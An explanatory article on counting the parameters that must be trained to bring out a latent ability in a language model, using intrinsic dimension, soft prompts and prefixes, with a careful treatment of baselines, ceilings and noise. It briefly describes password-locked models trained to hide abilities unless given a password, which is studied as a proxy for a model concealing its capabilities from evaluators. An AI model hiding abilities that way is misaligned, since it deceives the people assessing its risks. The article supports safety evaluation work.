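# Counting the parameters needed to unlock a capability in a language model

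## What is being counted, and where the idea came from

A language model can often do more than its ordinary answers show. It may fail a set of arithmetic problems when prompted, then solve most of them after a little further training, too little to have taught it arithmetic. One way to measure how close the model was to showing that ability is to keep nearly all of it fixed and find the fewest parameters that must be trained to bring the ability out. The method grew out of work on small image classifiers in 2018. Researchers applied it to language models in 2020, and some now propose it as an aid to safety evaluation.

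The count is of a model's parameters, also called weights. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition, and most of its parameters are numbers it multiplies by. A language model takes a text prompt and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. BERT-Base, a small model that Google released in 2018, has about 110 million parameters, while current models have billions or more.

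Pretraining sets a model's parameters using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data, and in full fine-tuning every weight may change. Alternatively, the model can be frozen, meaning its original weights stay fixed, while training changes only a small set of added or selected numbers. The size of that set is the parameter budget.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, it lowers the loss

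$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token. Put plainly, each token of the example should become more probable given the tokens before it.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers instead of being given examples. A program scores them, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per sampled answer. SFT, by contrast, pushes the model to learn everything in an example answer, including its incidental wording.

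### Shown ability and latent ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines two useful terms. A model exhibits a capability if it produces good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may simply be hard to find.

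Their definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which are the main concern of parameter counting. The broader term, latent capability, means an ability that the model's weights already support but that its ordinary prompted answers do not show. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between competence and performance. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, give the example of a bilingual person who speaks one language all day but is no less competent in the other. They also demonstrated the effect in small image generators trained on coloured shapes. At one stage of training, an ordinary prompt for an unseen combination of size and colour failed, but directly changing the network's internal values produced the right picture.

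Elicitation is getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether by prompting, training or editing its internal activations. Teaching is training that adds an ability or knowledge the model lacked. The training method does not determine which of the two has happened. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that SFT on a stronger model's solutions may give a model new behaviour, while RL held close to the original model may only make existing behaviour more frequent. They also point out that a language model gives some nonzero probability to almost any text, so "the model could already produce this" is trivially true. They therefore ask what the model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training, which means the line between elicitation and teaching depends on the budget. This is probably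 the right approach, and it is a reason to want a number rather than a yes or no.

The same paper contains a formula that explains how two models with equal scores can differ so much. RL usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another equal the original odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta R/\beta)$, where $\Delta R$ is the difference in reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises a model's accuracy from one in a thousand to about 96%, but from one in a billion to only 0.002%. On a test of a few hundred questions, both models would probably have scored zero before training. In an actual training run, the second model would do even worse, since it would almost never sample a correct answer to reward.

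Real models of similar size show the same pattern. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical RL training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failed attempts far more often than Llama did. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of those habits before RL, it caught up with Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers. The scores alone don't show whether the fine-tuning taught Llama to backtrack or brought out something its weights already supported.

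Greenblatt and colleagues removed that ambiguity by building hidden abilities into models. They trained these password-locked models to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, without the password, often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long written answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

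An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs more than its prompted score. METR (2024), an organisation that tests advanced models, asks evaluators to estimate what a model could do after plausible enhancement, because someone may fine-tune it inside the company, or after its weights are published or stolen. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A latent capability and one that must still be taught can start from the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the latent one may need so little data and computing that people with few resources could bring it out, while the other sits behind a higher and more predictable barrier.

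### Intrinsic dimension

The parameter count as a measure of difficulty comes from Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Their opening example needs no neural network. Take 1,000 adjustable numbers and require that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on through ten groups. A solver has 1,000 numbers to play with but only ten conditions to meet. From any solution there are 990 independent directions in which to move and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is what remains:

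$$d_{\text{int}} = D - s = 1000 - 990 = 10,$$

with $D$ the number of parameters and $s$ the dimension of the set of solutions.

For a neural network nobody can work out $s$ by algebra, so Li and colleagues estimated $d_{\text{int}}$ by experiment. They fixed the network's starting parameters $\theta_0$, drew $d$ random directions in the full parameter space, and allowed training to move only along those directions:

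$$\theta^{D} = \theta_0^{D} + P\,\theta^{d}.$$

Here $\theta^{d}$ is the list of $d$ trained numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all $D$ parameters. Every weight can change, but the network has only $d$ degrees of freedom. The researchers then repeated the training with larger values of $d$ until solutions appeared. In the toy problem, this happened at $d = 10$, as expected.

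Real tasks have no sharp line between solved and unsolved, so Li and colleagues counted a task as solved at 90% of the score of an ordinarily trained network. The smallest $d$ that reaches this threshold is $d_{90}$. Requiring 100% made the measurement erratic, because near that score a tiny change in accuracy greatly changes the measured $d$. A network with 199,210 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, had a $d_{90}$ of about 750. For balancing a simulated pendulum, $d_{90}$ was 4. When they shuffled the digit labels at random, so that a network could only memorise them, a larger network of the same type had a $d_{90}$ of 190,000.

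Across 20 networks of different widths and depths, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, while $d_{90}$ on the digits varied by a factor of only 1.33, so the extra parameters were mostly redundant. But all of these networks started from random weights, so $d_{90}$ measured everything each one had to learn.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, kept the equation but used a pretrained language model as the starting point $\theta_0$. Setting the $d$ trained numbers to zero therefore gives back the pretrained model. The count now covers only what the task requires beyond pretraining, which makes it relevant to latent ability.

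For RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with about 355 million parameters, storing a full matrix $P$ with $d = 1000$ would have taken 1.42 terabytes. The researchers instead used the Fastfood transform, a product of structured random matrices that can be applied without storing $P$. In the variant that gave the lowest counts, one of the $d$ numbers for each layer scaled that layer's changes, so that training could concentrate changes in the layers where they helped most. For each model and dataset, the researchers ran 100 trainings, with $d$ from 10 to 10,000, and tried four learning rates each time.

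The two main tests were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000. The estimates of $d_{90}$ were:

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Tuning 207 numbers, fewer than one for every million parameters in the model, was enough to bring RoBERTa-Large to 90% of its fully fine-tuned score on MRPC.

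The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds because it is a share of the final score, and a model that always gives the more common answer already scores about 68% on MRPC. With a full score of 89%, the threshold is 80%, which is a little under three fifths of the way from 68% to 89%. The low counts are still remarkable, but they do not mean that training a couple of hundred numbers gives nine tenths of the improvement from fine-tuning.

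Aghajanyan and colleagues next pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured $d_{90}$ on six tasks every 10,000 updates. On these tasks, $d_{90}$ fell steadily as pretraining went on, although pretraining included none of them. Each threshold was based on the same checkpoint's full fine-tuning score, so better checkpoints generally had to reach a higher score, but they still needed fewer parameters to do it. Harder tasks had a higher $d_{90}$ throughout.

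They also compared existing models of many sizes and found lower counts in larger models, whereas Li and colleagues had found that size had almost no effect in networks trained from scratch. Their second result is weaker evidence because the models came from different groups that used different pretraining methods. Training models of many sizes with the same method would have been a cleaner test, but it cost too much. Still, both results fit the idea that better pretraining leaves less for fine-tuning to add.

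They interpreted $d_{90}$ as roughly the length of a description of the task, given the pretrained model, much as the rules of a chess variant take fewer words to explain to a chess player than to someone who has never seen a board. Anyone who has the original weights and the random seed that generates $P$ needs only the $d$ trained numbers to rebuild the fine-tuned model. For MRPC on RoBERTa-Large, those numbers take up less than a kilobyte, though how many bits of information they carry is a separate calculation. A short description also leaves less room for memorising. For a model trained this way on $m$ examples, their bound on how far test error can exceed training error grows as $\sqrt{d/m}$ and does not depend on the full size $D$.

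These results alone don't show that fine-tuning elicited the ability to spot paraphrases. Aghajanyan and colleagues wanted to explain why fine-tuning works so well on small datasets, and their models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in missing words, so there were no prompted answers to compare against. Later studies made that comparison, including *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), which trained randomly chosen parameters of newer models.

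### Why every count is an upper bound

If 207 numbers are enough, the true minimum is 207 or less. The experiment doesn't rule out that another method could succeed with 150, and Aghajanyan and colleagues thought the true minimum was probably much lower, since random directions are a crude choice.

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, tested directions taken from fine-tuning instead of random ones. They fully fine-tuned BERT on a task, saved the weights after every epoch (one pass through the data), and extracted the main directions in which the weights had moved. Then they started again from the pretrained model and trained only along those directions, using 32 per layer on most tasks. The average score across eight language tasks was 81.2, compared with 72.5 for the same number of random directions and 82.1 for full fine-tuning.

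The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the embedding and classification layers remained fully trainable in every condition and the directions came from a full fine-tuning run on the same task. Taken to the extreme, choosing directions this way makes the count meaningless. If the only direction is the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fully fine-tuned ones, training a single number, the distance along that line, is enough to recover the fully fine-tuned model. A low count is informative only if the directions were chosen without using a solution to the task. Random directions meet that condition, which is a good reason to keep using them even though they are wasteful.

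The number of parameters needed also depends on the training signal. Morris and colleagues trained 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on grade-school math problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the score from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%. An evaluator who had tried only SFT would have greatly overestimated how many parameters the ability requires.

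Training can fail to find a good solution even when a subspace contains one. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives this as a reason to abandon global random projections in larger models, where they are hard to optimise. It uses LoRA instead, which writes each weight change as the product of two thin matrices.

An evaluator would most like a lower bound, a proof that no smaller number of parameters could work. Current theory does not provide one. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest dimension at which a random plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. They prove tight bounds for shallow networks in an idealised setting with unlimited data. For deep networks with ReLU units, a standard building block, they prove only an upper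 bound, because a lower one would require an explicit description of all the solutions, which nobody has. Even that proof would cover only random planes, so someone who chose the directions more cleverly might still need fewer parameters. A small count is therefore good evidence that few parameters are enough to unlock an ability, but a large count is much weaker evidence that many are needed.

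## Setting the baseline, the ceiling and the target score

A parameter count records what it took to reach some score, so the evaluator has to choose the score first. That means fixing five things before any training: a task, a set of test questions that training never touches, a baseline, a ceiling and a target. The baseline is the untrained model's score with the best prompt the evaluator can find. The ceiling is its score after full fine-tuning on the same data that the small updates will use. If a small update brings the model to a score $s$, the gap recovered is

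$$g = \frac{s - b}{c - b},$$

with $b$ the baseline and $c$ the ceiling. It is 0 if training achieved nothing and 1 if the small update did as well as training every weight.

Morris and colleagues report the numbers needed for an example. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by RL on hard maths problems and tested it on six benchmarks, from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to AIME24, a 2024 competition paper for strong school students. The average score was 40.3 before training and 55.2 after full fine-tuning. With 13 trained parameters it was 50.1, so

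$$g = \frac{50.1 - 40.3}{55.2 - 40.3} = \frac{9.8}{14.9} \approx 66\%.$$

With 196 parameters the score was 53.2, which is 87% of the way from the baseline of 40.3 to the ceiling of 55.2. Both percentages depend heavily on how the baseline and ceiling were set.

### The baseline

Morris and colleagues took both numbers from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the same figures, to the decimal on all six benchmarks, for Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model as it comes out of pretraining. The Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions and answer questions, and it is much better at maths. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested both under one set-up. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model scored 59.7, the Instruct model without any added training scored 77.3,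 and the model that Zeng and colleagues had trained from the base scored 77.9.

If Morris and colleagues in fact trained the base model, the 66% stands. If they trained the Instruct model, as their label says, it is far too high. A rough correction is possible on the five benchmarks that both groups used (all but GSM8K), although it mixes two groups' measurements:

| Baseline, average of five benchmarks | Gap recovered, 13 parameters | Gap recovered, 196 parameters |
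|---|---:|---:|
| Base model, 30.7 (Zeng and colleagues) | 64% | 85% |
| Instruct model, 43.2 (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | −33% | 45% |

On the second baseline, the 13-parameter model is slightly worse than the model it started from.

GSM8K scores show the same problem within a single paper. The untrained 7B model scores 88.2% in the experiment above, but the baseline was 76% in the 13-parameter experiment from the previous section, for which Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K alone. The 88.2% comes from Zeng and colleagues, who wrapped each question in Qwen's chat template, asked for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box, and always took the most probable next token. Morris and colleagues don't state the prompt or the answer-checking rule behind the 76%.

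The prompt or the grader probably explains most of the 12-point difference, since instruction training is unlikely to have made the model that much worse at grade-school arithmetic. The grader may have rejected correct answers because of their format. According to a note in the *Algorithm Baselines* of verl, the open-source software used for training, some of verl's GSM8K scores count only answers written after a row of four hash signs, and a more flexible rule might raise them. The note concerns a different model, so this explanation is a guess. The scores for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct show a similar discrepancy. One table gives its untrained score as 76.0%, but elsewhere the same paper describes 70% after training as a gain of more than 10 points, which implies an untrained score below 60%.

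The second experiment's ceiling appears only as a line on a graph, but it can be worked out. With 120 parameters the model scored 95% and, according to the paper, recovered 95% of the improvement, which puts the ceiling at about 96%. The 13-parameter results then look like this:

| GSM8K comparison | Baseline | Score | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained on GSM8K | 76 | 91 | 96 | 75% |
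| Trained on hard maths problems | 88.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 103% |
| First row with the second row's baseline | 88.2 | 91 | 96 | 36% |

The last row is hypothetical, but it isolates the effect of the baseline. The same trained model recovers either 75% or 36% of the gap, depending on the baseline. For the 120-parameter model, the same change lowers the figure only from 95% to 87%. A careless baseline therefore distorts the results most at small parameter budgets, which is where someone would look for the smallest sufficient number of parameters.

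Published baselines are often too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and found that most had understated the untrained model's score. Better prompts, worked examples in the prompt, recommended sampling settings or a better way of extracting answers could have produced much of the reported gain without training. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewarding answers at random raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 21.4 points, from a baseline of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured that baseline at 64.3%, which would leave a gain of about 6 points.

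A reader of the forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that a better test set-up might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too. The authors agreed that both models should be tested in the same set-up, but said they could not do this because, as far as they knew, the trained weights from the papers had not been released. The objection is right, so nobody should correct a baseline by substituting a higher one from elsewhere. The same objection applies to the −33% above.

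Two models can be scored in the same way even if their sampling settings differ. Zeng and colleagues always took the most probable token when testing models before training but sampled more freely afterwards, because models trained with free sampling often repeated themselves when restricted to the most probable token. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the sampling settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. For parameter counting, it is probably fairest to use the same questions and answer-checking rule throughout, and to search over prompts and settings as thoroughly for the untrained model as for the trained ones. The search should go beyond sensible prompts, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored higher with a passage of meaningless Latin filler before the question than with their dedicated maths prompt.

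This searching needs questions separate from the final test, or the final score will partly reflect a lucky choice. Zeng and colleagues set aside MATH500 for the final test and another 500 problems for validation, and used the rest for training. Recent test questions are also safer. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, one RL-trained model gained 7.3 points over its base model on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025, and they saw signs of the same overfitting in other RL-trained models.

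### The ceiling

The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. verl lists GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that range from 92 to 97 depending on the training method. With a baseline of 76, a score of 91 recovers 94% of the gap to the lower figure and 71% of the gap to the higher one. Zeng and colleagues found larger effects in Mistral-Small-24B. RL starting from the base model reached an average score of 49.6, but only 33.5 when they had first fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on general-purpose example answers. After 100 steps of RL, sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 gave a score about 6 points higher.

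The full fine-tuning run needs as much tuning as the small updates. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and kept the best. For the six-benchmark table, however, they copied the ceiling from a run they had not tuned themselves, which favours the small updates.

A ceiling can be too high for a fair comparison. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had been fine-tuned on solutions written by larger models, and it scored 95.9 on MATH500, far above the 77.9 from RL on the base model. But solutions from a stronger model may teach the weaker one something new. If so, a small update trained by RL would look bad against that ceiling for failing to recover knowledge that wasn't in its training data.

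### The target

Once both ends are fixed, the evaluator has to decide how much is enough. The $d_{90}$ of the intrinsic-dimension studies asks for 90% of the fully trained score. That made sense for networks that started from random weights, and for Aghajanyan and colleagues, whose language models started with a random classification layer. It works badly for a model that can already answer questions. As a share of the gap, 90% of the ceiling amounts to

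$$\frac{0.9c - b}{c - b} = 1 - \frac{0.1c}{c - b}.$$

With a baseline of zero this is 90%. As the baseline rises it falls, and it reaches zero when the untrained model already has 90% of the ceiling score. Applied to the three comparisons from Morris and colleagues, the two targets give very different counts:

| Test | 90% of the ceiling | Parameters needed | 90% of the gap | Parameters needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
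| GSM8K, baseline 76 | 86.4 | at most 13 | 94.0 | at most 120 |
| GSM8K, baseline 88.2 | 82.5 | 0 | 91.4 | at most 13 |
| Six-benchmark average | 49.7 | at most 13 | 53.7 | at most 392 |

In the middle row, the untrained model already passes the first target, so $d_{90}$ is zero and the experiment measures nothing. On the six-benchmark average, changing the target multiplies the number of parameters needed by 30.

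The choice of target can also distort comparisons between models. Morris and colleagues report that larger models need fewer parameters to come within 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance. If that means 95% of the final score, as the wording suggests, part of the trend may arise simply because larger models start closer to that score. A share of the gap between the prompted and fully fine-tuned scores is the better target for elicitation because it counts only improvement beyond prompting. However, it is very sensitive to noise when the gap is small.

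### Noise

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If they are a random sample of problems of their kind, the standard error of a score near 90% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1319}} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}.$$

The gap between 88.2 and 91.7 is only 3.5 points, and both ends carry this error. Treated as independent, they give the gap a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 to 6. For the gap recovered, the usual approximation is

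$$\text{SE}(g) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + g^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-g)^2\sigma_b^2}}{c-b},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score. At 90% recovery this comes to about 30 percentage points for the gap of 3.5, and about 4 for the gap from 76 to 96. An evaluator with the smaller gap cannot tell 60% recovery from 100%, and should find a harder test.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because every model answers the same questions and some of the error cancels when the models are compared. Hochlehnert and colleagues use this by averaging each model's result on each problem over repeated runs, then comparing the models problem by problem. This requires per-problem results, which papers often leave out.

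Sampling answers also adds noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across repeated runs of the same model. Scores varied most on AIME24, which has 30 problems, and AMC23, which has 40. Those two tests account for 55% of the 14.9-point gap in the six-benchmark average, because the average gives them the same weight as GSM8K. One more correct answer on AIME24 raises the share of the gap recovered by almost 4 percentage points. This noise is probably why the model in Morris and colleagues' table scores slightly lower with 49 parameters than with 13, and lower with 6,272 than with 392.

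Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs on tests this small. When Zeng and colleagues averaged 32 runs on AIME24, the base model's score fell from 3.3 to 0.3 and the trained model's from 20.0 to 15.6. Repeated runs give a more precise score on those 30 problems, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing on so few.

This helps explain recoveries above 100%. On GSM8K, with the ceiling at 91.7, the 13-parameter model recovered 103% and a model with 100,352 trained parameters recovered 131%. The first beat full fine-tuning by about one question out of 1,319 and the second by 1.1 points, both within the noise. The uneven search over learning rates may also have contributed.

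Full fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compared ways of getting a model to give short answers. Fine-tuning closed 86.9% of the gap at the median but −16.5% on average, largely because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself. Using that average as the ceiling would have made the ceiling worse than the baseline and the formula's results meaningless. A recovery well above 100% is a reason to retune the full run. If a smaller update still beats the full run on the validation questions, its test score is a better ceiling.

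### When there is no trustworthy ceiling

Aghajanyan and colleagues reported no $d_{90}$ where full fine-tuning failed to beat always guessing the most common answer, which is the right policy when there is no gap to recover. A ceiling that exists but is too low is harder to handle. If the model could do better than the people who wrote its SFT examples, the ceiling may reflect the writers' ability rather than the model's. Password-locked models avoid this problem because the score with the password shows how much ability was hidden, but ordinary models have no such reference score.

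If a program can check the answers, the evaluator can set the ceiling with RL, which does not train the model to imitate demonstrations. Otherwise, the evaluator can measure against the demonstrations, as *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* did. A recovery of 100% then means the model does as well as the demonstrations, and a higher figure is a legitimate result. The evaluator can also drop the ceiling and count the parameters needed to reach a fixed score that matters for some outside reason, such as the pass mark of a professional exam.

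An evaluator who uses a ceiling that may be too low should report the share of the gap recovered as an upper limit, because a higher ceiling would reduce that share. The 87% recovered with 196 parameters would fall to 52% if the model's true ceiling were 65 instead of 55.2.

The evidence suggests that a few short training runs give a poor estimate of the ceiling, though they take less compute than full fine-tuning. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) describes attempts to restore small models' abilities after removing some of their layers. For a Llama model, a curve fitted to short runs predicted full recovery in maths, but the actual recovery was 0.58. The fitted ceilings for a Qwen model and a SmolLM2 model were too low, at 0.10 and 0.04, and longer training reached 0.29 and 0.34.

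## Training only the input: soft prompts and prefixes

After fixing the task, baseline, ceiling and target, the evaluator has to choose which numbers to train. The option closest to ordinary prompting is to train part of the input and leave every weight unchanged. Searching for a better text prompt is slow because you can't change a word by a tiny amount and check whether the answer improves. But a language model first converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Llama-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, uses 4,096 numbers per token. An embedding doesn't have to match a real token, so training can adjust its numbers gradually, like any other parameters.

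Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, called the trained vectors a soft prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a length $p$ and give $p$ vectors their starting values.
2. Embed the $n$ tokens of a training question and put the $p$ vectors in front of them, which gives a matrix $[P; X]$ with $p + n$ rows.
3. Run the frozen model on this matrix and calculate the usual SFT loss on the example answer.
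4. Work backwards through the model to find how each number in $P$ affects the loss, and adjust only those numbers.
5. Repeat with new examples. The same $P$ goes in front of every question.

Lester and colleagues trained their soft prompts for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. Their learning rate was 0.3, which is 300 times the rate they used for full fine-tuning.

The trained vectors influence the answer through attention. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, alternates between feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. In an attention layer, every position has a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. Position $i$ compares its query with the key at position $j$ to get a score $s_{ij}$. It then averages the values, giving position $j$ the weight

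$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_r \exp(s_{ir})}.$$

The attention weights at each position add up to 1. Most layers have several attention heads, which compute their own weights in parallel with different queries and keys.

A soft prompt adds $p$ positions that all later tokens can attend to. Its trained vectors enter only at the model's input, and the frozen weights calculate their keys and values in every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the prefix, which sets those keys and values directly in every layer. Both methods use the same loss and frozen weights. Any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix, made of the keys and values that the model would have calculated from it, but most prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt.

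### The size of the smallest step

In Llama-3-8B, a soft prompt takes 4,096 numbers per vector. The model has 32 layers, with keys and values of width 1,024, so each prefix position takes

$$32 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 = 65{,}536$$

numbers, or 16 times as many.

| Length | Soft prompt | Prefix |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 655,360 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 6,553,600 |

Even 100 soft-prompt vectors amount to only about 0.005% of the model's parameters. But a soft prompt's length can only change by whole vectors, which is too coarse for counting parameters precisely. A single vector has 315 times as many numbers as the 13-parameter update that Morris and colleagues trained, so an evaluator who varies only the length could never discover that a few dozen numbers are enough.

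Applying the random projection from the intrinsic-dimension studies to a soft prompt would allow any number of trained parameters below the prompt's full size. This would probably work reasonably well, since earlier studies found that trained prefixes have a low intrinsic dimension.

### Catching up with full fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts on T5, a family of Google models with between 77 million and 11 billion parameters. Their benchmark was SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Soft prompts of 100 vectors scored below full fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters. The largest model averaged 90.5 with soft prompts, using 409,600 trained numbers per task. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and worked examples in an ordinary text prompt,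 scored 71.8. T5-Large, which is over 220 times smaller, beat that score with a soft prompt.

Most T5 models needed more than one vector to do well, and going beyond 20 added little. The largest model did well with a single vector of 4,096 numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same pattern with random directions.

Lester and colleagues' comparison with full fine-tuning was fairer than many because they ran a similar number of search trials for each method on single tasks, 40 for soft prompts and 37 for full fine-tuning. However, they used the same development questions to choose when to stop training and to report the scores, which probably makes the scores slightly too high. One of the eight tasks had only 56 such questions.

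Li and Liang had tested prefixes on much smaller models. They trained GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, and measured the overlap with human-written text using a score called BLEU:

| Trained part of the model | BLEU |
|---|---:|
| All weights | 68.2 |
| Prefix, about 250,000 numbers | 69.7 |
| Soft prompt, 1 vector | 48.1 |
| Soft prompt, 10 vectors | 62.2 |
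| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | 61.9 |

The soft prompts had far fewer parameters than the prefix, so the two methods weren't compared at equal size. But going from 10 vectors to 20 didn't help, which suggests that the soft prompts were limited by where the vectors entered the model rather than by how many there were. Prefixes did less well at summarising news articles with another model, BART. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure, compared with 35.05 for a prefix of 0.1% of the model's size and 36.05 for one of 2%.

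On another table-to-text dataset, WebNLG, GPT-2 Medium with a prefix scored 62.9 on topics that appeared in training, slightly below full fine-tuning at 64.2. On new topics it scored 45.6, compared with 27.7 for full fine-tuning. An evaluator who used full fine-tuning to estimate the model's best possible score on new topics would therefore have underestimated it by at least 17.9 points.

LoRA has since become the standard method. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, note that soft prompts and prefixes lengthen the input and so increase the compute needed to run the model, whereas LoRA's changes can be merged into the weights. The extra compute hardly matters in an evaluation. Their more important objection is that neither method directly changes the feed-forward layers, where many researchers suspect that models store facts.

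In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) expect soft prompts to outperform any text prompt on frontier models if there is enough training data. They are extrapolating from very small networks, in which a soft prompt of six vectors outperformed every possible sequence of six real tokens.

### What a prefix cannot do to attention

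If a prefix could only select among skills that a model already had, every success would reveal a latent ability. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, argue for something close to this, starting from the attention formula. Suppose that a prefix of length one sits at position 0. Position $i$ now has an extra score, $s_{i0}$, so its attention to an input token $j$ becomes

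$$A'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(s_{i0}) + \sum_r \exp(s_{ir})} = A_{ij}\,(1 - A'_{i0}).$$

The numerator is unchanged, and the denominator has one new term. If a position gave three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratio is still 6:3:1, and no prefix can change it.

The output of the attention head changes in an equally simple way. If $t_i$ is the output without the prefix and $v_0$ is the prefix's value, the new output is

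$$t'_i = A'_{i0}\,v_0 + (1 - A'_{i0})\,t_i.$$

The prefix mixes a fixed vector into the attention head's output, and the input affects only how much of that vector is mixed in. Full fine-tuning can change the scores $s_{ij}$ and so make the head attend to different tokens.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, but a prefix of length one stayed at 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

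Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2. Since the input did not indicate which task to do, the model picked the right one about a quarter of the time. In a very clear case of elicitation, a prefix for a single task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. They think that the model was computing all four answers in parallel and that the prefix's fixed vector biased the next layer towards one of them.

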